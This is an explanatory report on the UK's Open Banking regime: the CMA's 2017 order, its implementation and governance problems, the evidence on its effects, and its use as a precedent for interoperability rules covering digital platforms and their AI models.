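# UK Open Banking as a precedent for interoperability rules in digital and AI markets

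## What did the UK order its banks to do, and how does it work?

Open Banking is the United Kingdom's system for letting bank customers share their account data with other firms and make payments through them. It dates from 2017, when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts (checking accounts) to open those accounts to outside firms over a common technical interface. The CMA did this to promote competition, and the system could produce useful services without weakening the large banks' hold on their customers. Open Banking has since become a precedent in arguments about other markets. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, pointed to banking as a sector where compulsory interoperability had worked, and asked what large digital platforms could learn from it.

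### The problem the CMA found

The CMA opened an investigation into retail banking in November 2014 and published its findings in August 2016. Land and Roberts, who both worked on the reform at the CMA, write in *Open Banking, the UK Experience* (2021) that the older and larger banks had held over 80 percent of the market for many years. These banks did not have to work hard to keep their customers, and newer banks found it difficult to win any. Few people shopped around or switched, so the CMA reasoned that the large banks had little business to win or lose, and therefore little reason to cut prices or improve their service. Overdraft users and small businesses were the worst affected.

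Current accounts were hard to compare partly because their cost depends on how each customer uses them, including how often the customer goes overdrawn, for how long, and how much money they leave in the account earning nothing. Without the customer's transaction history, a comparison website can give only a rough answer. The CMA wanted customers to be able to share that history through an app and get a comparison based on their own account use.

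In a press release of 2 February 2017, *Open Banking revolution moves closer*, the CMA estimated that overdraft users would save an average of £180 a year and other current-account holders £92. These estimates cover a whole package of reforms, of which Open Banking was only one part. The package also required banks to alert customers who were about to slip into an overdraft and to publish a monthly maximum for unarranged overdraft charges, which were bringing in £1.2 billion a year.

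### Copies and connections

Banks had already tried a simpler way of sharing data. In 2015, under a scheme named Midata, the six largest began letting customers download a file of their own transactions. Customers had to find the file on their bank's website, save it, and upload it to the service that would analyse it. The software did not work on Apple devices. Land and Roberts write that take-up was very low.

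Midata was a case of data portability, which means that a user can move a copy of their data from one service to another. The copy starts to go out of date as soon as it leaves the bank. A comparison site can still use it, since last year's transactions are enough to work out which account would have been cheapest. But an app that warns of upcoming overdrafts needs an up-to-date balance each day, without the customer having to download another file. A file also cannot be used to make payments.

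Those services need interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange data or functions continuously. Vertical interoperability connects a platform with services that complement it, as when an accounting app connects to a bank account. Horizontal interoperability connects direct competitors, as when users of two rival messaging services can write to each other. Open Banking is mostly vertical, although banks also use it to show customers their accounts at other banks. The CMA did not have to create the horizontal link that matters most in banking, the ability to pay someone at another bank, because it existed long before 2017.

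### What the order requires

The CMA made the *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* on 2 February 2017. Its data-sharing rules bind Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, Nationwide, the Royal Bank of Scotland group (now NatWest) and Santander across the UK, and Danske Bank, Bank of Ireland and AIB in Northern Ireland. People in the industry call these nine firms the CMA9.

The nine banks must publish, in a form that software can read, their branch and cash-machine locations and the prices, charges and terms of their current accounts and small-business loans. This read-only part of the order has been in force since 31 March 2017. Anyone may use the information as they like.

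The read/write part gives outside firms access to a customer's own account, with the customer's explicit consent. "Read" access lets a firm see the transactions, and "write" access lets it start a payment. The CMA set a start date of 13 January 2018 and excluded businesses with a turnover of £6.5 million or more. The banks must provide all of this free of charge through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another.

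The CMA told the nine banks to set up and pay for the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), whose legal form is a company called Open Banking Limited (OBL). The OBIE would write common standards for the APIs, data formats and security, and publish them free of charge. Land and Roberts explain that the CMA did not write the standards itself because the job was too big to finish before the legal deadline for making the order. *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (Kirstin Baker, 2022) gives that deadline as six months from the final report, with one possible extension of four months.

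Letting incumbents pay for the body that writes the rules for their competitors is risky, because incumbents gain when disagreements cause delay. The CMA's *Explanatory Note The Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* (2017) lists the steering group's members: one for each of the nine banks, five with equal voting rights for interests such as fintech firms and smaller banks, two customer representatives, and observers from the Treasury and three regulators. In a vote between the nine and the five, the banks would win. The CMA's safeguard was an independent Implementation Trustee, whom the banks appointed with the CMA's approval. The trustee chaired the group and, when the banks could not agree, made decisions that bound them.

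Banks were already facing a requirement, under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), to give authorised firms access to payment accounts when customers asked for it. The directive, which the UK put into its own law as the Payment Services Regulations 2017, let each bank choose its own technical standard, so a developer would have had to build a separate connection for each design or pay an intermediary to do it. The CMA's order added a common standard, which spread beyond the nine banks the order covered. Other banks had to comply with PSD2 anyway, and the CMA expected them to adopt a free standard rather than invent one. By 2021, according to Land and Roberts, close to 99 percent of current-account customers were with a provider that had adopted the common standard.

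The order covers fewer types of account than PSD2. The CMA could impose duties only for the products it had investigated, so the order applies to current accounts, while PSD2 covers payment accounts in general.

### One consent, from the app to the bank and back

Suppose that a customer wants a budgeting app to read their current account. The firm behind the app is a third-party provider: it holds permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, and it uses the banks' APIs with the customer's consent. The usual sequence runs like this:

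1. The app shows the customer which data it wants and why. The customer agrees and picks their bank from a list.
2. The app sends the request to the bank's API. The bank checks the firm's digital certificate, which shows that the firm is who it claims to be and has the right permission.
3. The app passes the customer to the bank's own app or website, where they log in as they normally would. The budgeting firm never sees the password or fingerprint.
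4. The customer chooses which accounts to share and confirms.
5. The bank sends the customer back to the budgeting app with a one-time code. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that works as a limited key. It opens those accounts for that kind of data and for nothing else.
6. The app presents the token each time it needs fresh data, until the consent lapses or the customer withdraws it.

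A single payment works the same way, except that the customer consents to a specific amount and payee. Under the older method, "screen-scraping", customers gave a firm their banking password and the firm logged in as them. The bank could not easily tell the firm from the customer, and the firm could see everything the customer could.

### Sweeping, with numbers

The CMA thought that sweeping, the automatic transfer of money between a customer's own accounts, could put particular pressure on the banks. A sweeping service can move spare cash from a current account that pays no interest into a savings account that does. It can also move money back to keep the current account out of overdraft.

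Take an illustrative case. A customer is £500 overdrawn for 30 days, and the bank charges 40 percent a year, which is about what Land and Roberts report for British overdrafts. With simple interest the month costs

£500 × 0.40 × 30/365 = £16.44.

A rival lender offers the same £500 at 20 percent:

£500 × 0.20 × 30/365 = £8.22.

The rival uses read access to watch the balance, pays in the money before the account drops below zero, and uses write access to collect it after payday. The customer saves £8.22, or just under £100 over a year if this happens every month. Their salary, card and direct debits stay where they are. Because a rival can compete for the borrowing without winning the account, customers' reluctance to switch no longer protects the large banks' income from this borrowing.

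Customers who were often overdrawn or left large balances idle were also among the banks' most profitable. The CMA expected the banks to respond more sharply to rivals who pursued these customers than to rivals who pursued others. The scheme also assumes that someone can lend profitably at 20 percent to people who regularly run out of money, which an API cannot guarantee.

Sweeping uses variable recurring payments, in which the customer gives standing permission for payments of different sizes within limits they set. The nine banks must support these payments free of charge when they are used for sweeping. In its July 2026 consultation, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation*, HM Treasury proposed keeping a requirement of this kind.

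### Late and over budget

The January 2018 date matched the deadline for PSD2, and at least some of those involved thought it unrealistic from the start. Several banks missed it. The CMA's *Directions for BOI 2017* (2017) record that Bank of Ireland expected to open its account data in August 2018 and payments in September. Barclays also asked for a later launch. According to the CMA's *Directions for RBS 2017* (2017), the Royal Bank of Scotland group gave notice on 5 December, less than six weeks before the deadline, that business customers on one of its platforms would have to wait until February. Four banks met a separate deadline, mainly for mobile-app functions, and the Open Banking Implementation Entity announced that the CMA had issued formal directions to five others.

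Even where the connection worked, customers could face as many as 12 consent screens in the early versions, and they could give up at any one of them. A bank can technically comply with an access rule and still lose its competitors a good deal of business with such a process, so the standards came to cover the steps customers go through as well as the code.

The CMA had planned for about two years of work, but the work did not end until 2024. The trustee's timetable was revised in November 2017, July 2018 and May 2020. Baker attributes the revisions to new requirements, changed circumstances and, in some cases, banks that needed more time. Some of the extra time therefore went into building a larger system than originally planned.

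Costs also overran. The nine banks agreed a budget of £2 million to start the programme. In its final report of 2016, the CMA estimated that supporting the Implementation Entity and the trustee would cost the industry no more than £20 million. By 2021 the actual cost had passed £150 million, over seven times the estimate. The estimate and the actual cost both cover only the central body and exclude what the banks spent on their own systems.

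The £150 million figure comes from an independent investigation by Alison White, which began in September 2020 after a complaint about the OBIE and its former leadership. White reported in October 2021 that the former trustee had not ensured proper management of the organisation. The company had a board of two for most of that trustee's tenure. "Too much power was vested in too few people", White wrote. White blamed the CMA and the nine banks as well as the managers, because the CMA and the banks had each left governance to the other.

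The CMA then asked Baker, one of its own non-executive directors, what it should learn from the affair. Much of Baker's answer goes back to the two-year assumption, since a small body that would soon close did not seem to need elaborate governance. The trustee had to both run the OBIE and police the banks that funded it. The banks had to use their best endeavours to make the OBIE comply with its agreed arrangements, but had no clear role in governing it. A core team of three to six people at the CMA, all with other duties, oversaw the whole project. In late 2019 the trustee proposed adding a non-executive director to the board, but the CMA's staff deferred the idea to a later discussion about Open Banking's future, and it never reached the CMA's executives.

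Baker still considers the technical side a success and partly credits the loosely worded order, because a detailed one would have needed rewriting as the technology changed. The loose wording also left the CMA, the OBIE and the banks arguing over what was in scope. Baker's main recommendation is that any such project have fixed points at which someone must check whether the original assumptions still hold. The review made no findings about the banks' conduct, so it does not establish how much of the delay came from obstruction and how much from ordinary problems with old computer systems.

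### Who runs it now

The 2017 order and the Payment Services Regulations are still the legal basis of Open Banking, and OBL still maintains the standards. Oversight has been moving to the FCA. The government named the FCA lead regulator in its 2024 policy paper, the National Payments Vision, and the joint committee of regulators that had been planning the next phase has closed (FCA, *FS25/4*, 2025).

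That committee had agreed that OBL should have a successor, with the working title "Future Entity", to set standards for every participant and not only for the nine banks. The FCA told trade associations that it wanted the industry to establish a suitable body in 2026. OBL and the Smart Data Group (SDG) put themselves forward. The FCA hired the consultancy KPMG to run an assessment, and Duncan (2026) reported in *OBL and SDG scored on Open Banking future entity proposals* that an industry panel scored OBL higher in every category. The industry then chose OBL to coordinate the next phase. In September 2026, while the Future Entity was still being designed, the steering group for the design work appointed an independent chair, according to bobsguide's *Ezechi Britton Appointed Independent Chair to Lead Design of UK Open Banking* (2026).

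The legal powers were also not yet in place. Duncan (2026) reported in *Updates on Open Banking Future Entity and framework in Mansion House speech* that the government had committed to lay the necessary regulations under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 by the end of 2026. Under the Treasury's plan, the FCA would decide which banks must use the common standards and which firms must pay for the Future Entity. The Future Entity would monitor compliance but could not enforce it.

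The plan would also allow the FCA to let banks charge, in some circumstances, for access they must now provide for free. Free access helped small firms enter the market, but HM Treasury argues that it gives banks little reason to invest in new services, and reports concern about large companies using free APIs at great scale.

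## What has Open Banking changed, and what has it not?

Open Banking now carries billions of data requests a month, but the banks that had to build it still hold most of Britain's current accounts. The CMA called it a "major success" in 2022, and the economics consultancy Oxera called it a "qualified success" a year later. Which description fits better depends on the measure. People use the system heavily, new firms have built on it, and some customers have gained, but there is much less evidence that it has weakened the large banks.

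### How much people use it

In October 2026 third-party providers made 3.13 billion successful API calls to the nine banks, up from 2.92 billion in September, according to Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats*. A call is a single request, such as one for an account balance. The average call took about a third of a second, and more than 99 percent succeeded. In June 2026 Open Banking Limited counted 2.81 billion calls and 18.81 million user connections, which is about 150 calls per connection that month, or five a day. Many of these calls presumably come from apps refreshing their data in the background.

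A user connection is one customer's link with one reporting bank brand. Open Banking Limited cannot tell when the same person appears at two brands, so someone who links a Lloyds account and a Halifax account to one budgeting app counts twice. Open Banking Limited's *Unlocking the everyday* (2026) nevertheless describes 17 million connections as "17 million people" in a headline. Joachim, a data scientist at Open Banking Limited, notes that the figures cover only the nine banks' brands, so they also undercount by leaving out anyone who connects an account at another bank.

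Surveys count people directly, but their results can conflict with other published figures. Using a 2020 FCA survey, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) found in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* that about 15 percent of UK consumers used products that relied on Open Banking, which would be roughly 8 million adults. The FCA reported close to 4 million active users in 2021, so the two figures cannot be measuring the same thing.

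Customers made 40.16 million payments through Open Banking in June 2026: 32.43 million single payments and 7.73 million sweeping payments, which move money between a customer's own accounts. About 51 million UK adults have a current account, so the average was less than one payment per account holder that month. But payments rose 57 percent in 2025, to 351 million, and sweeping payments nearly doubled.

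Most shopping still goes through cards. *Unlocking the everyday*, based on analysis by the consultancy EY, estimates that businesses could save £1.6 billion a year if online customers paid directly from their bank accounts, compared with the £39 million they save now. For purchases in shops, it estimates that they could save £1.9 billion, compared with £2 million now. Merchants like the lower fees and faster settlement, but The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* reports that inconsistent protections and operational complexity still put them off.

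### New firms and services

If access to bank data makes it easier to start a financial firm, investment in such firms should rise after a government requires or encourages banks to share it. In an earlier version of their study, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) tested this with the rules of 168 countries, 49 of which had adopted their main Open Banking policies by October 2021. They compared venture capital investment in fintech firms before and after adoption, with countries that had not adopted such policies at the time as the baseline. The number of deals rose by a third and the amount invested doubled.

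Investment in digital-asset firms did not change, which makes it less likely that the adopting countries were simply having a general fintech boom. But adoption was more common where consumers already trusted fintech firms with their data. The estimate also averages over very different systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the UK's common standard.

Ma's *Open Banking and Competition in Banks and Fintech* follows individual apps. Its main sample is the 1,000 most downloaded finance apps each month in the UK and in each of 19 EU countries, starting in January 2018. A firm needs permission in each country to use the banks' interfaces, so the same app can have access in one country but not another. Suppose an app has permission in France but not yet in Poland. A redesign would affect its downloads in both countries, so Ma subtracts the change in Polish downloads from the change in French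 downloads. Ma also removes changes that affect all finance apps in a country and controls for local advertising.

After an app was authorised, its downloads rose 17.4 percent, its monthly active users 19.2 percent and its revenue 19.5 percent, relative to the same app elsewhere. Start-ups gained more than established fintech firms, and apps that relied heavily on data gained more than others. Apps that had no authorisation of their own but connected through an authorised firm also gained, though less.

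The main doubt is about timing, because a firm may seek authorisation in countries where it already expects to grow. Ma finds no difference in trends before authorisation, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The revenue figure is also less reliable than the downloads figure. More than half of the monthly observations show no revenue, and Ma adds one to every value before taking logarithms. With that many zeros, the estimated percentage depends partly on the unit in which revenue is measured.

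### Benefits to customers

The strongest causal evidence from the UK concerns loans to small and medium-sized businesses. Babina and colleagues used a rule that made the nine largest banks share the account data of business customers with annual sales below £25 million. Firms just above and just below that line should otherwise be similar. The researchers took firms with sales between £10 million and £40 million in 2016 and calculated

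effect = (change among firms below £25 million) − (change among firms above £25 million).

The outcome was whether a firm took a loan from a lender it had not used in the past three years. In the 2025 version, eligibility raised the chance of this by 1.53 percentage points, a 29 percent increase relative to the average rate of 5.3 percent. Most of the new lenders were not banks. Firms that began borrowing from non-banks also paid less interest.

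This result concerns Commercial Credit Data Sharing, a separate policy, though it is often cited as evidence for Open Banking. Every firm in the comparison was above the £6.5 million turnover limit for the read/write part of the CMA's order. The study is good evidence that rival lenders use bank data when they can get it, but it does not measure how the 2017 order affected the smaller businesses it covers.

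For consumers, Babina and colleagues report only associations. In the 2020 survey, 9 percent of consumers shared data for advice, such as budgeting, and 6 percent shared it for credit, with little overlap between the two groups. People who shared data for advice scored higher on financial knowledge. People who shared it for credit were 12.6 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 10.8 points more likely to have a personal loan. However, people who want to borrow have a reason to share their data with lenders, so the higher borrowing may reflect demand for credit as much as any effect of data sharing.

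*Unlocking the everyday* puts the total benefit at £2 billion a year. Of this, £1.4 billion comes from small businesses spending less time on bookkeeping and invoices because their accounting software receives transactions automatically. Credit and debt management accounts for £370 million and savings for £77 million. Open Banking Limited commissioned the analysis from EY. No public data show how many people use each type of service, so EY had to assume adoption rates, which the report describes as directional. Most of the estimated benefit comes from office administration, although the CMA was mainly concerned with overdrafts and current accounts.

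Overdrafts did become cheaper, but largely for reasons other than Open Banking. In April 2020 the FCA stopped banks from charging more for unarranged overdrafts than for arranged ones. That year banks' overdraft income after loan losses fell from 28.5 percent of the amount lent to 10.1 percent, according to the FCA's *Strategic Review of Retail Banking Business Models* (2022). The FCA attributes the fall largely to its new rules and to temporary interest-free overdrafts during the pandemic. These other causes make it hard to check the savings that the CMA forecast in 2017. Unlike Open Banking, a price rule helps customers without requiring them to sign up for anything.

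### Why sharing data for credit can hurt some people

Babina and colleagues also built a model of who gains from data sharing. In the model, a customer's own bank always sees their transactions, and a rival sees them only if the customer agrees. Who gains depends on what the rival does with the data.

An advice firm uses the data a customer shares to learn what they need. This improves its product, which attracts more customers and encourages more firms to enter. Customers who share nothing also gain, because they have more firms to choose from and pay no penalty, as they are no more expensive to serve.

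A lender uses the data to estimate whether the customer will repay. Without data sharing, the customer's bank can undercut rivals for safe borrowers and leave the rivals with risky ones, which economists call adverse selection. Fewer rivals enter the market because they expect this. Data sharing reduces the problem, but it also gives lenders a reason to be suspicious of anyone who refuses to share.

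A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. There are 100 borrowers. Each of the 50 safe ones costs a lender £20 a year in expected losses, and each of the 50 risky ones costs £80. A rival lender that cannot tell them apart expects an average cost of £50. Competition is weak, so it adds a margin of £30 and charges everyone £80. (The example leaves out the bank's ability to keep the safe borrowers, which would push the rival's price higher.)

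Now borrowers can share their data. Thirty of the safe ones do. The other 20 safe borrowers refuse because they value their privacy, and the 50 risky borrowers refuse because their data would count against them. Lenders cannot tell these 70 people apart, and their average cost is

(20 × £20 + 50 × £80) / 70 = £62.86.

If new lenders enter and competition cuts the margin to £10, borrowers who share their data pay £30 and those who refuse pay about £73, so everyone pays less than the original £80. If the margin falls only to £20, those who refuse pay about £83. Data sharing has then made credit more expensive for risky borrowers and for safe borrowers who want privacy.

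People who refuse to share their data because they value privacy also protect risky borrowers. If all 50 safe borrowers shared their data, lenders would know that anyone who refused was risky and would expect a cost of £80 before adding any margin. But if nearly everyone refused, few new lenders would find it worth entering the market, and prices would not fall much for anyone.

When Babina and colleagues calibrated the model to UK evidence, using mortgages for the credit case, all customers benefited in the model. This result is a prediction based on how strong competition would be, and nobody has yet observed it. Their business data fit the less encouraging part of the theory, since the new loans went mainly to firms that had borrowed before.

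Using World Bank surveys from many countries, Ma finds that after countries adopted Open Banking, people borrowed less from formal financial institutions and more from informal lenders. The shift was larger among people with lower incomes. It is unclear whether this is good or bad for poorer borrowers. Ma warns that the survey defines formal and informal lenders loosely, so some fintech lenders may count as informal.

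Other people are outside the system. The FCA says competition may not help customers with low balances, heavy users of branches, charities and businesses in riskier industries. Among people who are indifferent or averse to digital banking, satisfaction fell from 86 percent in 2017 to 78 percent in February 2020.

### Pressure on the large banks

The large banks have lost some market share. The FCA's 2022 review gives the following shares of personal current accounts, by number of accounts:

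| Banks | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest | 68% | 64% |
| Larger challengers, such as Santander and Nationwide | 26% | 24% |
| Mid-sized banks | 4% | 4% |
| Starling and Monzo | 1% | 8% |

These figures overstate the change. The number of accounts grew from 87 million to over 100 million, because many people opened a second account and kept their first. If the shares hold for the whole market, the four largest banks grew from about 59 million accounts to about 64 million. Only around a quarter of the accounts at Starling and Monzo were main accounts, compared with 55 percent across the market, so the two banks would have closer to 4 percent of main accounts.

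Little of Starling's and Monzo's growth seems to be due to Open Banking. They are banks, so they can see their own customers' transactions without asking anyone for access. The FCA attributes their growth to easy account opening and good mobile apps, and says that lower regulatory barriers helped digital banks enter the market. The large banks then copied many of the app features. Open Banking may have helped slightly, for example by letting customers see several accounts in one app, but market shares don't show how much.

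Switching banks also remains uncommon. The Current Account Switch Service, which moves a customer's payments to a new bank, handled a record 1,457,165 switches in 2023. The number fell 18 percent in 2024, and in 2025 fewer than 2.1 percent of account holders switched, according to Retail Banker International. Nationwide, one of the nine banks under the order, had the largest net gain between July and September 2025, with 41,450 customers. Monzo, a newer bank, had a net gain of 9,934. City AM's *Monzo lost one current account switcher for every two gained in 2025* reported that Starling, another newer bank, had a net loss of 8,433 over the year.

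Sweeping was meant to put pressure on the banks even if customers did not switch accounts, so low switching does not prove that the policy failed. If sweeping were working on a large scale, the banks should be earning less from each account. Between 2018 and 2020, the four largest banks each earned about £104 a year from a typical personal account, just over half of it from the use of cheap deposits and about a quarter from overdrafts. In 2022 the FCA found it difficult to identify any material effect of competition on the large banks' current-account revenue. Sweeping payments have grown a great deal since then, so this finding may be out of date.

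The four banks' average return on equity before tax fell from about 27 percent in 2015–17 to 18 percent in 2018–20. The FCA attributes the fall to thinner lending margins, especially on mortgages, along with lower fees and the loan losses banks expected in the pandemic.

The best evidence that Open Banking itself hurt incumbents comes from Ma's study of banks across Europe. Ma compared banks' app-store descriptions from 2018 with those of authorised Open Banking firms from 2023, and counted banks with unusually similar descriptions as highly exposed to the new competition. These banks ended up with 12.5 percent less lending and 9.3 percent fewer deposits than less exposed banks. Their operating income fell by 5.3 percent, but their operating costs fell by 8 percent, and overall profitability barely changed. The losses were concentrated among larger banks.

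This is what one would expect if Open Banking took business from incumbents and they cut costs in response. But a bank whose app resembles a fintech app also competes with digital banks that depend little on Open Banking, and the study period includes the pandemic. Ma's method does not separate these causes, so part of the lost lending may have gone to rivals that would have grown without the policy.

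## What does the Ada Lovelace Institute's report take from banking?

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power* (Pavel, 2022) on 17 November 2022, when Open Banking was almost five years old. The report is about how new rules and institutions could take power over data away from a few large companies. Valentina Pavel, the lead author, drew on an international working group of academics, lawyers and policy specialists, which met ten times over a year. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, and Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, chaired the group. The report deliberately looks ahead to 2030 and beyond, so many of its proposals are ideas for discussion rather than finished policies.

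Pavel argues that only Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft have the data, computing capacity, engineers, money and users to offer services that individuals and smaller firms depend on. These companies learn from a huge number of interactions, buy or copy other firms' innovations, and use their strength in one market to enter the next. They can also afford to lobby lawmakers and delay enforcement in court. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to offer some interoperability, for example between messaging services, but Pavel thinks it does too little to support other business models.

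The report proposes opening up platforms to other services, taking control of data back from dominant companies, creating non-commercial institutions to manage data, and involving the public in technology policy. It uses banking to argue for the first of these changes. Pavel describes a future in which people could use several social networks from one independent app, or replace a platform's feed algorithm with one from a news organisation or a charity. This would require both vertical and horizontal interoperability.

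### The passages on banking

Banking takes up only a few sentences of a long report. The main passage is part of Pavel's argument for compulsory interoperability on large platforms. Pavel starts with telecoms, where customers can keep their number when they change provider and call people on other networks. In banking, Pavel writes, interoperability rules let third parties "facilitate account transfers" between banks and use transaction data to build new services, which "opened up the banking market for new competitors".

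Pavel gives no figures for this and cites no study. The passage doesn't name the UK or Open Banking, and "account transfers" could mean moving money or switching banks. If it means switching banks, the credit belongs largely to the Current Account Switch Service, which is separate from Open Banking.

Open Banking appears by name only in a text box by Ian Brown, a specialist in internet regulation, on ways for people to control who receives their data. In India, major banks are developing a system in which licensed aggregators gather account data with the customer's consent and pass it between institutions. Brown gives Open Banking as an example of a different approach, in which users' own software connects to providers through shared open standards. He also describes an option that would reveal less than either. A mortgage lender could send a small program to an applicant's bank to check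 whether the applicant's income is above a certain level, without seeing the transactions.

The same box quotes *The Open Banking Standard*, which the Open Data Institute published in 2016, before the CMA made its order. The *Standard* recommended an "open, federated and networked solution" instead of a central hub. With a hub, every request passes through one system, whose operator could become a new gatekeeper. In a federated design, each bank runs its own API to a common specification, and apps connect to the bank directly.

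Open Banking's data connections work this way, but its governance was much more centralised, with a single standards body and a trustee. Neither Pavel nor Brown discusses these arrangements in the report, although the banks might never have agreed on a common design without them.

The report mentions banking briefly in two other places. In a second text box, Brown says that most debate about interoperability, including in banking, has taken place within competition law, and argues that data protection and consumer law matter just as much. Pavel ends the section with questions for further discussion, including one the report does not answer about what lessons telecoms and banking hold and whether there is a "recipe" for opening up markets while protecting privacy and security. Pavel describes compulsory interoperability as a tool that merits further exploration. The report uses banking as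 an example to show that governments can impose it, not as evidence of how it would affect platforms.

### Remedies for platforms, including their AI models

Brown's second text box matches sources of platform power with possible remedies and the problems each remedy could cause. In simplified form:

| Source of power | Remedy | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data about each customer, combined across services | Continuous data sharing under the customer's control; stricter limits on collection and use | Customers need several accounts and face take-it-or-leave-it terms; firms collect and profile more |
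| Raw customer data on a large scale | Competitors get access to statistics | Less reason to collect data |
| Statistical data on a large scale | Competitors get access to models, or to some of their functions, through APIs | Less reason to collect data and train models |
| Power to limit competitors' contact with customers | Open APIs or standard protocols | Complex design; standards that shut competitors out |
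| The platform's own core services | Publicly funded open components that platforms must support | Technical complexity; pressure to build in government surveillance |
| Control of the user interface | Support for rival feeds, advertising services and apps; equal prominence for competitors | Technical complexity |

Open Banking resembles the remedies in two of these rows. Read access to accounts is a form of continuous data sharing under the customer's control, and write access lets another firm start a payment through an open API. The UK did not require its banks to do anything like the remedies in the other four rows, so Open Banking offers little direct evidence about them.

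Two of those four rows concern data and models used in machine learning. Large platforms have far more data for training models than their competitors do, and Brown suggests that competitors could receive statistical summaries, such as which search results people click on. Suppose 1,000 people type the same search and 700 choose the third result. A smaller search engine could use these totals to improve its ranking without learning who made the searches. Rare searches are harder to share safely, because a search made by only one person may reveal who that person is.

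Brown also suggests giving competitors access to the models themselves, or letting them use particular functions. A small social network could send a post to a large platform's hate-speech model and receive an estimate of how likely it is to be hate speech. The small network would not have to collect its own examples or train its own model, and the platform would not have to hand over a copy of the model.

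However, a company has less reason to pay for training if its competitors share the benefit. For example, a model might cost £10 million to train and earn its owner £15 million if nobody else could use it. If free access for competitors cut those earnings to £8 million, the owner would lose £2 million by training the model. If competitors instead paid £3 million for access, the owner would earn £11 million, and training would be worthwhile. Brown's table does not specify whether competitors would pay. The problem is smaller in banking, because a bank has to record its customers' transactions whether or not it must share them.

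Brown took this risk more seriously in an earlier version of the table, published in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *From ‘walled gardens’ to open meadows* (2021). That version rated weaker incentives to collect data as a minor problem where competitors got access to data, but rated weaker incentives to collect data and train models as a major problem where they got access to models. Brown explained that data is usually cheap to gather, while models can be very expensive to develop. Brown thought the effect on innovation would depend on whether the extra competition made up for the weaker incentives, and that regulators should judge this case by case.

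The 2022 table has no ratings. The accompanying text presents weaker incentives to gather data mainly as an advantage, because platforms would no longer try to collect as much as possible about everyone.

### Where the argument came from

The 2021 essay makes a stronger claim about banking than the report does. Brown wrote that the forces entrenching large platforms also exist in other industries, and that interoperability rules had "overcome" them in many of these, most recently in banking. As evidence, Brown cited the hundreds of small fintech companies that Open Banking had enabled to serve over 4 million individuals and small businesses. These numbers show that many firms and customers used the system, but not that the large banks lost power.

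The difference matters, according to the essay, because a large platform has much less reason to let competitors connect than to let complementary services do so. It may welcome complementary services because they make it more useful and often supply it with more data, but it often uses technical and legal limits to keep competitors out. A platform can therefore have a thriving market of add-ons and remain as dominant as before. Pavel calls for full vertical and horizontal interoperability but does not mention that Open Banking is mostly an example of the vertical kind.

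Both documents draw on the Digital Competition Expert Panel's *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), usually called the Furman review. The UK government set up the panel in September 2018 under the economist Jason Furman, and Coyle was one of its five members. The panel recommended a digital markets unit that would set a code of conduct for the most powerful platforms. Where doing so would help competition, the unit could also require platforms to let users move their data continuously, to adopt open standards, or to give competitors access to some of their data.

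The panel called Open Banking "an instructive example" of how policy can overcome technical problems, poor coordination and companies' lack of incentive to cooperate. It credited an "adequately funded body with the teeth to drive development and implementation". It concluded that governments should compel at least some firms to take part, because progress would otherwise be slow or might not happen. It also concluded that governments need to work actively to get the system running, since agreeing on common standards is not enough. The panel suggested a similar approach for digital markets, in which only the largest businesses would have to comply but would work with a wider group.

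These lessons are about how to get such a system built, and the UK's experience supports them fairly well. The panel had little evidence about results because it reported only 14 months after Open Banking began. It saw signs of "some success" and noted that around 200 organisations were seeking permission to offer account information services. It also described the Implementation Entity as "governed by the CMA", which Alison White's investigation later undermined.

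The panel used Open Banking as an example of what it called personal data mobility, in which a user asks one company to share particular data with another. It treated systems built on open standards separately, because in those the whole service works with competing services, as email does. Its examples of such systems came from the internet rather than banking.

The panel also saw problems in extending data mobility to social networks. If a user's friend reads their posts through an app with poor privacy standards and the app misuses them, it is unclear who is responsible. The same question arises when harmful content passes from one company's app to another's. It suggested that only apps that meet certain standards might be allowed to connect, much as the FCA authorises firms that use bank data.

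The Digital Competition Expert Panel warned that today's largest companies may be best placed to benefit from AI, because machine learning depends so much on data. But it was more cautious than Brown about access to the products of that data, and thought that requiring a company to open raw data would more often be proportionate than requiring it to open insights in which it had invested further. Brown's 2021 table included access to raw data as a possible remedy, but by 2022 Brown had rejected it on privacy grounds while keeping access to models. The panel also wanted strong privacy protection, for example by letting approved firms analyse anonymised data in a controlled setting. Choosing between the two remedies partly means weighing the greater privacy risk of opening raw data against the greater risk to investment of opening models.

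The review, the essay and the report share some authors and advisers, so their agreement on Open Banking does not amount to three independent assessments.

### How well the claim holds up

Brown's own research, *The UK's Midata and Open Banking programmes* (2022), gives a more limited account of Open Banking's achievements. The paper, published on 27 October, three weeks before the institute's report, traces the change from Midata's downloadable files to the CMA's compulsory APIs. Brown found that hundreds of firms had created a "thriving" market in complementary financial services, but that there had so far been "less impact on direct competition with incumbent banks".

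Pavel's claim that the rules opened banking to new competitors is therefore true in a limited sense. Firms that offer budgeting, accounting or payment services compete with banks for parts of their business, and many of them need access to bank accounts. But if "the banking market" means current accounts, the claim is doubtful, because the largest banks kept most of their market share and lost little of it to Open Banking. This matters because Pavel wants to make it harder for large platforms to remain dominant, and useful add-ons may not do that.

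Pavel and Brown do not expect interoperability rules to succeed on their own. Brown cites the competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who regards data portability alone as a "marginal" solution that large technology companies favour when they want to show good intentions. Pavel adds that the portability right in the EU's data protection law covers only data people provide themselves, while the most valuable data is often generated about them without their knowledge. Midata's failure fits this view, although its main problem was that the files were inconvenient to use.

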